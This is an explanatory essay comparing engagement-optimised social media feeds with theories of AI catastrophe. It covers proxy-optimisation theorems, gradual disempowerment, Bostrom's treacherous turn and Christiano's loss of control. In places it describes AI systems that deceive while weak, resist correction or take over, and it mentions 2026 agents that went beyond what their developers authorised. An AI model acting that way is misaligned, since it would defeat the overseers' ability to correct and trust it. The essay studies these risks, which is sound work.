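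A different critic argued from history that people try a new tool widely, notice where it gives silly answers and stop using it there. His example was the mathematician George Dantzig, who in the late 1940s invented the simplex method, a way of finding the best combination of quantities within given limits. Dantzig used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer calculated. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next included 200 bouillon cubes a day, and after several more attempts he went back to common sense. The critic also saw no sign that Part I had begun by the end of the 2010s, and asked why the gap between what is easy and what is hard to measure should matter more than other weaknesses of machine learning, such as its poor handling of cause and effect.

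Other readers answered that Dantzig could look at the vinegar and decline to drink it, whereas newer systems act before anyone has checked the result. Feeds partly support that answer, because they show a user videos before anyone checks the result, and an evening of videos she will regret looks much like one she won't. On the other hand, companies and researchers did notice the problem within a few years, roughly as the critic would have predicted.

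### Small harms that add up, and institutions that contain them

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who simulated the polarising recommender with Evans, describes another route to catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A "decisive" catastrophe comes from one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. In an "accumulative" one, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and loss of trust weaken political and economic institutions until a shock causes their permanent collapse. Suppose a society can survive shocks up to size 10, and three separate harms each lower that limit by 2. No single harm comes close to destroying the society, but together they lower the limit to 4, so a shock of 5 would now destroy it.

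In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over institutions without a sudden shock or a power-seeking AI. States need people's taxes and cooperation, and companies need workers and customers. This gives people some influence even over institutions that nobody designed to serve them. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose less by ignoring what people want, and those that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't. People who have lost influence over the economy then find it harder to use the state to get it back.

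Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor expect far less disruption. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how organisations work. They think developers would have to show that a system was reliable in minor roles before anyone gave it a major one, and that familiar methods such as auditing, monitoring and limits on access can keep people in control. They still take risks such as inequality and concentrated power seriously.

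Bostrom would reply that a treacherous machine would also have a good record in minor roles. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can test for. This disagreement matters a great deal, but evidence from ranked feeds cannot settle it, because a ranking formula does not behave differently when it is being tested.

### A theorem about what an objective leaves out

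All these accounts include systems that neglect something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when such neglect does unlimited damage. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, and limited resources force her to trade them off. She describes only some of these features to a robot, which raises a score based on those as far as it can.

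If this process settles down, every feature she left out ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its score, so the process would not have settled.

That result may be tolerable if the lowest value is not very low. The second theorem concerns how low it has to be. It assumes that, for any level of benefit the person chooses, moving far enough in any direction leads either to a state that available resources cannot support or to one below that level. In mathematical terms, the set of feasible and good enough states is "compact". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this condition, optimising any incomplete score will eventually push her benefit below any given level, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough.

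One of their examples is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total benefit is the sum of the four values. None can fall below zero, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers score only revenue and quality. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the software raises its score, the total climbs to 20, when all four values are 5, and then declines. When revenue and quality reach their maximum of about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being are both zero and the total is 14.1.

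The damage stops at 14.1 because those two features cannot go below zero. A simpler example shows how much such a floor matters. Two goods, a and b, share a budget of 10, and the true benefit is

benefit = ln a + ln b

where ln is the natural logarithm, which falls without limit as a quantity approaches zero. Let a be use of a product and b be whatever else the user needs, such as sleep. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 3.22. A company that maximises a alone drives b towards zero, and the benefit falls without limit. But if users leave once b falls below 4, the company has to stop there, because it loses all of a when they go.

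| Users leave when b falls below | a | b | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 3.18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| They never leave | Close to 10 | Close to 0 | Falls without limit |

With a floor of 4, users lose almost nothing compared with the best split, even though the company gives no weight to b. They may even end up better off than they started. If the product starts at a = 3 and b = 7, a company that cares only about a raises the benefit from 3.04 to 3.18.

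Neth makes this point against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Their theorem shows that optimising a proxy would be disastrous if the floor were low enough, but the floor may be high, and then "the lower bound rescues us". Neth also objects that their condition rules out any limit to how bad things can get, even though proxies also fail in worlds with such a limit. He suggests a simpler condition, that some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, optimising the proxy for long enough leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The example meets this condition when the product starts at 5 and 5, but not when it starts at 3 and 7.

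Neth acknowledges that these results concern the long run and do not show how soon the decline begins. They also concern the amount of benefit, so a fall "without limit" in the model does not mean extinction. Concluding that extinction would follow requires an explanation of how a system could reach such extreme states.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) links catastrophe to an AI's capability. It notes that most known cases of AI exploiting a flaw in its objective were benign, and that designers could usually fix the objective. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot told to maximise an arbitrary score would do everything it could to bring about the states that score highest, which might look nothing like the present world. The paper proves that, under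 certain conditions, almost any fixed objective that judges only outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, defined as a result below a chosen level of value. A designer could prevent this by specifying what people want in enough detail, but that would take an impractical amount of information.

The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do, and they show that the right limit makes the agent valuable as well as safe. Most feeds already operate under such a limit. A ranking system can only choose which existing posts appear and in what order, no matter how badly the company sets its objective.

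### What keeps feeds above the floor

The floor in the example stands for several real limits. Dissatisfied users leave, and companies watch closely for this. Companies also need users to stay solvent enough to interest advertisers. Laws can set a higher floor than users would insist on. If the court approves Meta's settlement, the app will close for a teenager at midnight even if she wants to keep using it.

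Several things could lead a user to tolerate a worse product. She will put up with more if all her friends are on the same app. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this trap among students. She may also fail to notice a slow loss. If Russell is right that a feed can learn to change what people want, that alone could make her tolerate more, because she would judge the feed by the tastes it had given her.

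Leaving a product also becomes harder as it takes on more of a person's life. Deleting a video app takes seconds, but giving up an assistant that handled someone's job applications, bank account and medical appointments would be much harder. And if companies earned most of their income from other automated companies, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would lose little when people left.

Even a high floor on welfare protects only the people who can leave. If a ranking formula encourages political parties to attack each other, citizens who have never used the platform still live under the resulting government. The formula also omits their welfare, and cancelling an account does not limit how far it can fall.

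Companies can also protect the omitted features by revising the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person can make steady gains by continually updating the robot's score to cover what currently matters most. This requires a robot that does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react, and does not interfere with the updates. In the example, someone who saw b fall to 4.5 would add sleep to the score before b fell further.

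Neth replies that this requires her to measure what was too hard to measure at the start. He prefers the more modest rule of using the best available measure and stopping when life seems to be getting worse. A company could follow this rule with a rough survey. But the rule assumes that people want to stop and that the system lets them. The first assumption is doubtful for a company whose revenue is still rising.

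### Feeds and catastrophes compared

| | Feeds in 2026 | Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares | Christiano | Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far ahead does the system plan? | Often one item or one visit, though companies disclose little | Years, with allowance for human opposition | Far enough to run companies and government departments | No single system has to plan far |
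| Who resists correction? | The owner, if it costs money | The machine | Many systems and the organisations that rely on them | Institutions under competitive pressure |
| Can people leave? | Yes, at some cost | No | Less and less | Less and less |
| How much of life is affected? | Attention, and some effects on politics and health | Everything | Most of the economy and the state | Several institutions at once |
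| Can people undo it? | The company can restore an old ranking, but some personal harm is permanent | No | Only until an uncertain point | Only while institutions still work |

The difference in planning is less clear than the others, because reinforcement learning and repeated testing can both reward effects that last beyond a single visit. Still, changing a user's taste over ten sessions takes much less planning than anticipating a regulator. To resist being changed, a system would have to represent its owners as people who might alter it and be able to stop them, and an ordinary ranking formula can do neither.

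Feeds most resemble Christiano's account when people resist correcting them. Meta's staff weakened a filter because visits fell, and three large platforms sued over California's law on addictive features. In each case, people defended a measurable objective against a change meant to protect users. But a government can fine those people, a board can dismiss them, and their motives can be explained without an unseen takeover. Christiano wrote that the early stages of losing control would look much like corporate lobbying. If he is right, someone who sees only lobbying cannot tell whether that loss of control has begun.

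A harm is not a catastrophe, as defined here, just because it affects many people. A feed with two billion users affects more people than most disasters do, and because they all use the same software, one bad change reaches everyone within days. A product that deprived every user of ten minutes of sleep a night would do enormous harm in total, but it would not be a catastrophe, because people would still have full power to change it.

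Harm to an individual can be as permanent as any catastrophe. Restoring last year's ranking does not help the parents of a teenager who has died. Reversibility matters to the larger question because a society that can still correct a system can stop further harm. For this reason, a commenter on Christiano's post thought that the intermediate states in his story would not last. The commenter expected that people who still had fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks, and that people who could no longer undo them would eventually lose nearly all control.

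### Whether feeds are an early form of the same danger

In his reply to Chiang, Scott Alexander rejected arguments from resemblance alone. A comparison of feeds with the systems in accounts of AI catastrophe therefore has to identify which mechanisms they share.

Incomplete objectives are one such mechanism. Social media feeds show that capable companies will tune software to a measure that omits things users value, and will keep that measure for years after their own staff object. This is evidence against the assumption that developers will notice a bad objective and promptly replace it. It doesn't support the other conditions a catastrophe needs, because the companies could keep their users only by keeping the feeds good enough, and their software could do little except reorder posts.

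Feeds and Christiano's account of AI catastrophe both involve choosing systems by their results. Engineers often release a ranking change because it won a test, without knowing why. Christiano expects people to choose far more powerful systems in the same way. Feeds are a fair small-scale model of this, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update is a better one. The company released it on good test results despite testers' doubts. In both cases, people could still recognise the problem afterwards. Christiano's account depends on a time when they no longer can, and there is no example of that among feeds.

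Feeds provide almost no evidence about a machine that protects its own goal. The treacherous turn is about systems that know they are weak, and feeds have no such knowledge. Suppose someone thinks companies had a 95% chance of being able to correct their feeds in 2026, whether or not Bostrom is right. Each successful correction should then leave her opinion of Bostrom unchanged. A critic of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore cannot cite the repair of YouTube's thumbnails to refute them.

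Newer software is more directly relevant to that question. In 2026 several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, went beyond what their developers had authorised. The harm was limited, but these systems could take many more kinds of action than a feed can.

In the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, feeds would help cause a catastrophe rather than be a small-scale version of one. That makes their claim easier to test. If feeds are weakening democratic institutions, careful trials should find lasting effects on trust or political hostility. So far, the effects measured over a few weeks or months have been small or undetectable, and nobody has established whether they accumulate. Another warning sign would be if platforms became harder to leave, which researchers could track by repeating the study of TikTok and Instagram every few years.

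This history also tests Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Institutions did respond to feeds, but slowly. More than seven years passed between the Facebook memo on outrage and the first jury verdict in Los Angeles. Society could tolerate the delay because feeds changed gradually and people could close them in the meantime. If a system did comparable damage in a month, a court that needed seven years could not act in time.
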